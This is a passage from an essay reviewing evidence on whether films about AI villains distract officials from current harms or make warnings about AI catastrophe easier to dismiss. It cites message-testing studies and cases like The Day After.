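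This study is weaker evidence about films. The participants read news headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the New York Times, and they didn't see a robot or hear HAL's voice. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while people watch a film for two hours and may remember it for decades. A film could therefore distract people in a way that headlines don't, although it could also have less effect because people know it is fiction.

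The experiments also measured concern, which people can have about several things at once, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. Freire and colleagues describe the claim of distraction as still contested, partly because Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle what happens to political agendas and funding. The numbers in the table are consistent with the view that officials spend too much time on the wrong problem.

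Film villains don't always make officials focus on the distant future. Reagan watched a film about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, then asked his generals about the security of the computers they already had.

### Warnings that sound like films

People who worry about a catastrophe have the opposite fear. They think films have made their warnings easy to laugh at.

Eden says that critics of AI risk often attack the plot of a film instead of the argument. He complains that some have attributed film plots to researchers who had taken care to reject them, and cites articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica. He thinks news stories with Arnold Schwarzenegger's half-metal face encourage readers to mock the subject. Eden takes the risk seriously and picked his own examples, so he shows that such dismissals happen but not how often.

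The disarmament groups that refused to campaign against robotic weapons in 2009 had the same fear. Their refusal is some of the best evidence available because the groups gave something up by refusing, even though they were only guessing how the public would react.

Another sign is that almost all the academics in Chubb and colleagues' study said that an AI more intelligent than people belonged in fiction. Films may have made the idea seem childish to them, or they may have judged the technology on its merits in 2020 and used "science fiction" to mean anything far off. We can't tell which from the interviews. Critics can also be dismissive without a film's influence. The Washington Post article that *Big bang, low bar* quotes alongside the Nature editorial cites people who compared worries about extinction to a religion.

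Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, come closest to measuring whether these villains mislead people. They want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes have made people think an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". When they tested messages on 1,063 people, warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and warnings about jobs and children did best.

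The result is useful to campaigners, but it can't show that films are to blame. Trippenbach and colleagues give three other reasons why a message about extinction might fail. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three would apply even if there were no films about robots. A message can also fail to move people who believe it. They also report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI.

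Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving everyone the same warning, mentioning *The Terminator* in half the copies, and asking how seriously people took it. The closest test so far is Carpenter's experiment with the name "killer robots", which made little difference to people's opposition to the weapons. But those weapons were a specific kind of machine that people could imagine an army buying. A reference to fiction may more easily weaken a warning about human extinction.

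Films have sometimes helped people take a danger seriously. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that a comet hitting Jupiter in the 1990s, the news coverage of it, and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* that followed together helped win political support for tracking asteroids. Ord is not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war that increased public concern. They think it worked because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

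In both cases, people could connect the film with a real event. Similarly, participants in the British focus groups on science fiction who took a frightening story seriously usually cited a real disaster to support it. For most of the time since The Terminator came out, people had no such event to cite. The attack on Hugging Face may be one, but Americans' general opinion of AI had barely changed by September 2026, and the pollsters didn't ask whether people now found the films more believable.
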